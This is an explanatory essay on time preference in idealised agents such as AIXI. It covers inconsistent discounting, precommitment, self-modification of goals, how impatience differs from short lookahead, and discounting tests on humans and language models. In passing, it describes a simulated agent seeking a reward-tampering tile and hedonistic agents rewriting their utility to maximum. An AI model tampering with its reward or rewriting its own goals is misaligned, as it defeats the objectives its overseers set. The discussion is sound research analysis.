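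No single list of weights can rank the rewards 4, 0, 0 above 1, 1, 3 in version A and below them in version B. A list that ranked the two paths equally would permit both choices, but it wouldn't explain either of them. The same argument applies to any utility function that depends only on the rewards, whether or not it is a discounted sum.

The agent's choice changes because a path that it takes in neither version has become less attractive. In a single decision-maker with fixed preferences, this would usually be a sign of confusion, but it is ordinary between two people. For example, a person might refuse to leave a cake with a friend who would eat it, then agree once the friend no longer likes cake. Theorem 22 therefore supports the reading of an inconsistent agent as a series of agents, each with its own definite goal.

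One can still invent a single goal for the whole series. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Such a function would also cover the equilibrium policy, but it has the same drawback as the relabelled rewards in Pitis's theorem and doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does.

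### The simulations of 2017

The simulation of endless postponement described earlier was one of several that Lamont and colleagues ran with different schedules. They used AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Aslanides had described the program in a master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016).

Over 200 steps, the agent could keep taking the reward of 4 or follow a six-step route that gave a reward of 1,000 at the end and returned the agent to the start. The agent planned by sampling possible futures, usually 10,000 for each decision and up to ten steps ahead. The researchers read its current plan from this search and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one planned at the previous step.

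| Schedule | What the agent did | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma$ up to 0.4 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma$ from 0.6 | Always went for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | Took the small reward, always planning to set out next | 792 | 200 |
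| Hyperbolic, $\kappa$ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Always went for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, $\beta=1.01$ | Small reward at first, large reward later | 15,412 | 0 |

With a geometric factor of 0.5, the agent wavered between the two rewards. The power-weighted agent took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two for a while, and finally went only for the large one. It did this without breaking the previous step's plan, as the theory predicts for a consistent schedule whose horizon grows. (The count would miss an action that broke only an older plan.)

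The results fit the theory less well than they seem to. With $\kappa=1.8$, setting out immediately is worth $1000/10=100$ under the hyperbolic formula, while taking 4 first is worth $4+1000/11.8$, or about 89, so an exact planner would set out at once. Over a ten-step horizon, the formula leads to endless postponement only when $\kappa$ is above about 8. The power schedule has a similar problem. At step 1, the large reward is already worth about 164 and six small ones total about 10, so the agent has no reason under this schedule to spend 100 steps on small rewards.

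Either the planner chose badly because of its sampling, or the program didn't use the formula as published. Lamont and colleagues report that they had to raise the number of samples to 100,000 for the power schedule because the agent otherwise behaved erratically. The simulated agent that never set out may therefore have had a fault in its planning as well as an inconsistent schedule, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of the two readings is right.

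### Tying the next self's hands

An agent that foresees a reversal may try to prevent it, which is called precommitment. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who knows that their resolve weakens in the evening, and pours the alcohol away in the morning. In the three-step game, removing the second self's option of stopping would raise the first self's value from 8 to 9, so the first self should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit to remove it. An agent that ignores the coming reversal would give up nothing, since it expects to get 9 anyway.

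Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue for the equilibrium policy over precommitment because an agent may have no way to commit itself, and because a plan fixed at the start may fit badly later in an uncertain world. The second reason matters for agents that can't prepare for everything, but it has less force for AIXI, whose policy already contains a response to every possible observation.

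Pouring the alcohol away doesn't change what the evening self wants. An agent that can edit its own program can go further and change the weights its later selves will use. If inconsistency were a defect of reasoning, we would expect an intelligent agent to use this ability to correct it, but if the weights are part of its goal, we would expect the agent to protect them.

### Whether an agent would rewrite its schedule

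The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents have a strong reason to keep their final goals. An agent judges a proposed change by its present goal, and a future self with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the present one. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he predicted that almost all systems would protect their utility functions, though he mentioned exceptions that would want to change them.

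Hibbard turned the argument into a proof that explicitly covers time preference in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He concluded that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will change neither its utility function nor its "temporal discount". But the proof assumes a constant geometric discount factor. Hibbard's general definition of an agent allows any sliding schedule with a finite sum, including a moving window, and restricting it to geometric weights removes exactly the schedules that cause reversals.

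Everitt and colleagues showed that the result depends on how an agent evaluates its own future. In their model, each action can also replace the agent's policy or its utility function. They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Its best move is to install a function that gives every outcome the maximum value. A chess agent of this kind would lose interest in winning.
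- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. It sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts which policy will be in charge. They prove that every policy it goes on to adopt will act optimally by the standard of its original utility function.

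The discount factor in this model is fixed, so the agent can't edit it, but it can adopt the policy of a more patient agent. Suppose a realistic agent with $\gamma=0.95$ faces the growing prize and can switch to the policy of an agent with $\gamma=0.99$. It declines, because the longer wait is worth less by its own discount weights. The agent with $\gamma=0.99$ declines the opposite switch, because by its weights the shorter wait is worth less. Each agent protects its time preference as it would any other part of its goal, and greater intelligence would only make it better at doing so.

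### Repair by the first self to get the chance

The theorems don't cover agents whose schedules are already inconsistent, but the same way of judging changes can be applied to them. A moving-window agent that ignores its later selves resembles the ignorant agent. It expects to carry out its plan, so it sees no benefit in rewriting anything and keeps postponing, even if a rewrite would take no time or resources.

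An agent that foresees the reversal would rewrite its later weights to match its present ones. By Theorem 13, this makes it consistent. The details fit the goal view better, although the change looks like the repair that the intelligence view predicts. If an agent with a two-step window makes the change at step 1, it collects 2/3 at step 2 and is indifferent to everything that happens afterwards. It has protected the goal it had at step 1 by overriding the goals that all its later selves would have had.

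The outcome also depends on when the agent gets the chance. Take hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=1$, and a choice between a reward of 0.85 at step 13 and a reward of 1 at step 14:

| When the agent fixes its weights | Weight on step 14 relative to step 13 | Choice at step 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.93 | Waits for 1 |
| Step 10 | 0.80 | Takes 0.85 |
| Never | 0.50 | Takes 0.85 |

Here, each self would install a different schedule and regard its own as the right one, whereas someone who finds a mistake in a sum reaches the same correct answer whenever they find it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, by Miller and Yampolskiy, similarly holds that an artificial general intelligence need not be irrational if it expects to disagree with its future self and tries to change or constrain that self.

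Growing patience is also a problem for the intelligence view. Gan and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95 and it prefers the 110 (a discounted value of 89.6 against 85.7). At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75 and it prefers the 100 (56.3 against 46.4). If the factor instead rises from 0.75 to 0.95, the agent prefers the 100 at step 0 and the 110 at step 1. At step 0 it then has a reason to stop itself from becoming patient. If patience were simply better reasoning, an agent that understood its situation perfectly would be trying to prevent its own improvement.

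A defender of the intelligence view can answer that a faulty agent may be unable to recognise its fault. An agent that uses a bad standard to judge a better one will reject the better one, but this doesn't make the bad standard a goal. Hibbard notes that the same is true of beliefs. If an agent used its present model of the world to predict how well a more accurate model would serve it, it would see no reason to switch. Judged only by whether the agent would switch, even a false belief would look like something it wants to keep.

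But agents can also correct beliefs by checking past predictions against what happened. A pure time preference can't be checked this way, since it doesn't depend on evidence. This supports the goal view better than the fact that agents would protect their schedules.

### A wrong discount factor

Some later work does treat impatience as an error. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, call an agent impatient if its discount factor is lower than the correct one, and they list both the discount factor and the utility function as part of the agent's "knowledge". But "correct" there means correct by the standard of the people the agent is supposed to serve, so an agent can have incorrect knowledge in this sense just because its goals differ from theirs.

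Their results distinguish impatience from bad planning. An impatient agent that otherwise plans perfectly may lose reward as measured by the correct discount factor, but being able to modify itself doesn't raise the limit on that loss. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its own discount factor and rejects changes that would make it choose less well by that factor.

An agent that plans almost perfectly has no such protection. Suppose its choices at the start can fall short of the best by at most 0.001, with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1. A modification that lowers its value from step $t$ onwards by $\delta$ lowers its value at step 1 by only $0.9^{t-1}\delta$, so it may accept the change whenever that product is below 0.001. At step 50, it might accept a loss of about 0.17. By step 89, it might accept a loss of 10, which is the most value an agent with this discount factor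 could have from then on. A lower discount factor makes the deterioration faster, since the agent then gives even less weight to a modification's distant effects.

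## Whether impatience can be told apart from short lookahead

An agent that passes up a large reward 60 steps away may not care about it, or may be unable to compute that far ahead. The indifferent agent has an unusual time preference, while the other lacks computing power, which even a defender of the goal view can count as a limit on its intelligence. But the two can behave identically, so anyone who wants to distinguish preference from ability needs some way to tell which one explains the behavior.

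### A schedule cut short by limited computing power

Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that has a time-consistent schedule with weights $d_t$ but can compute only $N$ steps ahead. At age $k$ it acts as if its weights were

$$\tilde d^{\,k}_t=\begin{cases}d_t & \text{if } t-k<N\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cut-off moves forward as the agent ages, so the schedule becomes inconsistent, like a moving window.

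The lists for neighbouring ages differ only in the weight of the one step that comes into view, so by the theorem on nearly consistent schedules, the agent's regret is at most the total weight of roughly the next $N$ steps after the first cut-off. For weights of $0.9^t$, this limit is about 2 when $N=10$, which is about a third of the highest possible score of 5.9. When $N=50$, it is about 0.05, or about half a percent of the highest possible score of 9.0. Lattimore and Hutter note that the effect of a cut-off on a single decision was already well known. Their example shows that the errors also don't build up badly over a lifetime.

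This regret is measured with the shortened list, which ignores everything after the first $N$ steps, so the agent may lose more when measured by its full schedule. With $\gamma=0.9$, 35 percent of the weight lies beyond step 10 but only 0.5 percent lies beyond step 50, so looking ahead 50 steps is nearly as good as unlimited lookahead. With $\gamma=0.99$, 61 percent of the weight lies beyond step 50.

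The shortened list describes two different agents equally well. One cares about later rewards but can't compute far enough to take them into account. The other gives no weight to rewards more than $N-1$ steps away. They make the same choices in every environment, but with a faster computer the first should look further ahead and might change its mind, while the second would have no reason to.

Lamont and colleagues simulated a world where an agent can take a reward of 4 at every step or follow a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. They report that a search must be at least seven steps deep to find the large reward, so an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ that searches only five steps ahead will keep taking 4. An agent with $\gamma=0.3$ does the same at any search depth, because it discounts the large reward too heavily for the route to be worth taking.

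| Lookahead | Agent with $\gamma=0.9$ | Agent with $\gamma=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Takes 4 every time | Takes 4 every time |
| 10 steps | Goes for 1,000 | Takes 4 every time |

The second row matches what the simulated agents did. But an unchanged choice is evidence of impatience only if the newly visible steps included something worth waiting for and the agent used the extra computing power to search deeper.

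Short lookahead can look like patience rather than impatience. The agent that looks only two steps ahead never takes the growing prize, so an observer might think it extraordinarily patient.

### Search depth as an engineering setting

Programmers who build approximations of AIXI have to choose a lookahead. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a mixture of simpler models that predict from recent history. For planning, it replaces the full tree of futures with a search that samples possible futures, mostly the promising ones.

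"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" points out that the ideal agent could plan for its whole remaining lifetime at every step, but that this would take far too much computation. In one of the paper's test worlds, a $4\times4$ grid with four actions and two possible percepts, each step of lookahead multiplies the number of futures by eight, so twelve steps give about 69 billion. The paper's agent instead uses "as large a fixed search horizon as we can afford computationally", which moves forward with each step. The horizon is 12 steps for the grid, 9 for tic-tac-toe, 4 for a version of Pacman and 2 for a simplified form of poker.

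Veness and colleagues say a longer search horizon makes the agent more capable but takes more computing time, as the intelligence view would. They didn't choose the length of the horizon to express a time preference. They also warn that the agent will seek information only if the benefit arrives within its search horizon, so they make it act at random some of the time. An observer who didn't know about the horizon might conclude that the agent placed little value on learning.

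An agent can also plan badly for reasons other than short lookahead. In one test, an agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, but only while seated, and it must stand up before it can open a door. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 30, opening the other gives −100, and listening gives −1. With the full search, the agent averaged 3.97 per step. With a cruder method that evaluates each action by assuming random behaviour afterwards, it averaged −0.97, about what it would get by listening forever. The cruder method presumably rated standing up poorly because an agent that then acts at random will often open the tiger's door.

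Both agents had the same model of the world, the same four-step horizon and the same number of simulated futures. They also weighted time identically, although the second one looks as though it doesn't care about the gold three steps away.

In AIXIjs, the discount function and the search horizon are separate settings. Aslanides notes that the effective horizon of most discount functions is much longer than the program can feasibly search. Some agents are supposed to explore for one effective horizon at a time, but the program uses the search horizon instead.

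In one demonstration in the thesis, an agent with a six-step lookahead is placed in a maze. The maze contains a reward dispenser and a tile that alters the agent so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent explores normally until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it and loses interest in the dispenser. Its reward function and discount schedule stay the same throughout. Someone who watched only the first part might wrongly conclude that the agent had no desire to tamper with itself.

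### Planning with one discount factor and scoring with another

An agent can also do better by looking less far ahead than it could. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The scoring factor is part of the problem and defines how well a policy does. The planning factor is a setting of the algorithm that searches for a policy. An agent with a perfect model of the world does best when the two are equal, but an agent whose model is estimated from limited data often does better when the planning factor is lower.

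The researchers tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The agent saw between 5 and 50 ten-step runs of random behaviour. It used these runs to estimate the rewards and the effects of its actions, then calculated the best policy for the estimated model. The researchers tried planning factors from 0 to 0.99 and scored each resulting policy in the true environment with a factor of 0.99.

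On average, the best planning factor lay between 0.4 and 0.65 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. By the rule of thumb that a discount factor $\gamma$ gives a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the scoring factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, but the agent did best by planning with a horizon of about two or three.

The reason is overfitting, which means fitting a model to the noise in a small sample. For fixed states, actions and rewards, a policy could be best if it is optimal under some set of transition probabilities between states. When $\gamma=0$, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward could be best, assuming there are no ties. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set that could be best. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number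 of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. In their environments, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to pick one that fits the errors in its model.

Their upper limit on the loss has one term for each side of this trade-off. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{score}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{score}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

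Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that could be best. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong factor, and it disappears when $\gamma$ reaches the scoring factor. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the agent gathers more data. The formula explains why an intermediate factor can be best, but it is too loose to help choose one. With a scoring factor of 0.99 and a planning factor of 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5, when the most any policy can earn is 100.

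Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when computing power, rather than data, was scarce. They gave a tree-search program an accurate simulator of a world too large to search completely, and let it sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures for each decision. An intermediate search depth gave the most reward at all three sample counts, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A deeper search spreads the same samples over many more possible futures, so its estimates are less accurate.

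Short lookahead can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance. An engineer who finds $\gamma=0.5$ in an agent's program can't tell how much the agent or its designer cares about the future without knowing whether the number is used for scoring or for planning. The faster-computer test also needs a second test that gives the agent more data, since an agent with a poor model may keep its lookahead short until it gets that data.

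Later work has refined the result. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best planning factor rises with the amount of data and when the learner puts more weight on accurate prior knowledge. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) derives tighter limits that depend on the structure of the environment. If actions have no effect on which state comes next, planning only one step ahead loses no reward. The paper's example is a system whose present recommendations don't affect the outcome of later ones. The more an action can change the agent's future position, the more reward a short horizon can lose. The results also suggest that short horizons help more when the agent sees only part of its world's state.

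But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering the discount factor doesn't help when the task is long and the rewards are sparse. If the only reward comes after 500 steps, an agent that plans two steps ahead has no reward within its horizon to guide its early actions.

The agents in the experiments plan as if one estimated model were exactly right. AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, so its plans already account for its uncertainty. By its own estimate, no policy can do better than the one it finds by planning with the discount weights in its goal, so it gains nothing by planning with different ones.

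### What behaviour alone can reveal

The faster-computer test requires access to the agent's hardware, but an observer often has only the agent's choices. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an observer can't tell impatience from short lookahead by looking at choices without further assumptions.

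They describe an agent as a planner combined with a reward function. The planner takes the reward function and produces a policy, and it may do so well or badly. The observer sees only the policy and wants to know both parts. Many pairs produce the same policy, and some are absurd:

- a perfect planner, with a reward function that rewards exactly what the agent does
- a perfectly perverse planner that always does the worst thing it can, with the opposite reward function
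- a planner that ignores rewards and simply carries out the policy, with any reward function at all

Watching for longer doesn't help, because these pairs match the policy in every situation, including those that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are also about as simple as any alternative, so an observer can't rule them out as contrived. A program can compute the policy from the true planner and reward function, and a few extra instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. That pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. An observer who used AIXI's universal prior would have the same difficulty. The observer has to bring in assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

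Time preference produces less exotic cases of the same problem. By Pitis's theorem, a policy that is best under one discount factor is also best under any other, given suitable rewards. The agent's beliefs about the world add further ambiguity. A proof by Jiang and colleagues implies that an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ ranks policies exactly as an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ does if the first agent thinks each action has an extra 91 percent chance of leaving it in the same state. An agent that seems impatient might therefore be patient but expect slow results.

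Even when an observer knows all the rewards and beliefs, a choice may not show whether the discount factor is high or low. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent goes left if its discount factor is very low or very high, and right if it is in between. Suppose the left branch pays 1 now and 6 after ten steps, while the right branch pays 3 after two steps:

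| Discount factor | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.27 | Left |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.92 | Right |
| 0.95 | 4.59 | 2.71 | Left |

The least patient agent goes left for the 1 and the most patient one goes left for the 6.

Steep discounting can also hide other differences between agents. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information as well as reward with one that values only reward. In a simulated diagnosis task with $\gamma=0.9$, the two behaved identically, making about six observations before acting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher. In a bandit task, the difference was 22 points.

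Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually taking the discount factor as given. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021) studied agents whose choices are slightly random in a known way. They proved that observing a single policy is not enough to determine the reward function. But an observer who sees how the agent acts under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover the rewards up to a constant.

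When the discount factor is unknown, the observer needs an event that changes the agent's expected future reward without changing its current reward. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* how such an event can be used to identify the factor. For example, if news of a pension rise in ten years makes people work less today, how much less they work is evidence of how much they value the future.

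These methods assume that the agent plans competently in some known way. If it might have short lookahead instead, the observer can vary the size of the later reward. Suppose an agent can have a reward now or one worth twice as much later, and accepts a delay of up to 13 steps. This fits a discount factor of 0.95, and it also fits an agent that weights all steps equally but can't see more than 13 steps ahead. Larger rewards separate the two:

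| Later reward, relative to the one available now | Longest delay accepted with $\gamma=0.95$ | Longest delay accepted with equal weights and a 13-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| 4 times as large | 27 steps | 13 steps |
| 8 times as large | 40 steps | 13 steps |

An agent that discounts will wait longer for a larger reward, but an agent that can't look ahead to step 14 won't wait for a reward there, however large it is. To confirm that the agent values one reward twice as much as the other, the observer can remove the delay and check whether the agent is indifferent between getting the smaller one for certain and a 50 percent chance of the larger.

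This test detects a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't show whether the agent lacks computing power or has a moving window of concern. The observer still needs the faster computer to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies, because someone could always propose a reward function that changes with the size of the prize or the speed of the computer. Most people would find such a function far-fetched, but that judgement is one of the extra assumptions that their result shows are needed.

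### Patient people who seem to discount

Human lookahead may fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed step. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson worked out how a perfectly patient person would behave if distant events were harder to evaluate than near ones.

In their model, a person imagines a future event and gets a noisy, unbiased impression $s$ of its value. The person also has a prior expectation $\mu$ of what such events are worth. Because the impression is unreliable, the best estimate lies somewhere between the two:

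$$\text{estimate}=\mu+D(t)\,(s-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}$$

This holds if values and noise are normally distributed and the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay $t$. The constant $\alpha$ is the noise variance added per unit of delay, divided by the variance of the prior. If $\mu=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a reward worth 100 looks like 100 with no delay, but on average it looks like 67 at a delay of 5 and 50 at a delay of 10.

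This is the familiar hyperbolic curve, which an unknown risk of death can also produce, but here the person is sure to survive and values every date equally. The apparent discounting comes entirely from caution about a poor forecast. The effect also depends on the prior, because someone who expected such events to be worth more than 100 would overestimate this one.

Unlike a pure time preference, the model predicts that better forecasters will seem more patient, and that the same person will seem more patient after gaining relevant experience or thinking for longer. These predictions are versions of the faster-computer test. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people who fit the model will reverse their choices but won't want to commit themselves in advance, because they expect their later selves to have the same aims and better information, which a commitment would waste. The model is therefore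 a poor description of someone who pours away the alcohol in the morning.

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea studied this question experimentally in *Complexity and Time* (2023). In an ordinary study of time preference, people say how much money today they would value as much as a larger sum some months later. The researchers added tasks with the same arithmetic but no waiting, in which a sum shrinks repeatedly at a known rate and the person is paid at once. For example, \$50 that shrinks by 4 percent twelve times is worth about \$31 to everybody, however patient they are.

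People made the same kinds of error in these tasks as in the ones with real delays, including the hyperbolic pattern and what looks like extreme short-term impatience. Those who made larger errors without delays also showed more of the usual anomalies with delays. The researchers conclude that complexity, not time preference, causes these anomalies.

That is strong evidence about the shape of the curve, because time preference can't affect a task that involves no time. It is weaker evidence about patience in general, since someone could do the arithmetic perfectly and still prefer \$90 today to \$100 next year. The experiments suggest that researchers have been reading too much into departures from geometric discounting, but they don't rule out that people differ in how much they care about the future.

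More intelligent people tend to discount delayed rewards somewhat less. *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discount, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in discounting between people.

Both the intelligence view and its rivals predict this correlation. More intelligent people might forecast better, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, or make fewer errors in difficult valuations. They might also have more savings and so need money today less, in which case the difference lies in their circumstances. The correlation is also weak enough that many intelligent people discount steeply, as the orthogonality thesis would predict.

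### Time preference in language models

Researchers have begun to give language models the same choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends this method by arguing that a forced choice between two options isolates preference from effort, attention and planning. Such a choice does not require a search through sequences of actions. But Enke and colleagues found that people make systematic errors even in valuations with no delay, so the choice can still reflect something besides preference.

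*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a hyperbolic discount curve fits the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, better than an exponential one. It also found that larger models have more coherent preferences in general. A hyperbolic curve in a model's answers could reflect a time preference of its own, but it could also come from training on text by people whose choices follow that curve.

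*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less orderly preferences when it tested models on choices between sums of money at various delays. A sensible discounter should choose the later sum more often as the extra payment rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, including several "thinking" variants that reason at length before answering, so they have no discount factor to estimate. The thinking variants are also a rough version of the faster-computer test, and in several of them the extra computation was not enough to produce an orderly time preference.

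Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far a model's choices shift when prompts encourage it to think of the future rather than the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. The two models only partly adapted their choices to people of different identities and places. Mazyaki and colleagues also report that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation favoured the future when making decisions for themselves as AI systems.

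The last finding is at most weak evidence for the intelligence view. The models that reasoned better also favoured the future, but the finding covers few models, and developers may have trained them to give answers that sound prudent. The models' response to prompts fits better with the earlier suggestion that a capable agent can serve whatever schedule it is given. In that case, we can infer little about any schedule of a model's own from its answer to a single question about money.

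Reports of AI progress also often give a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. This doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to the future.
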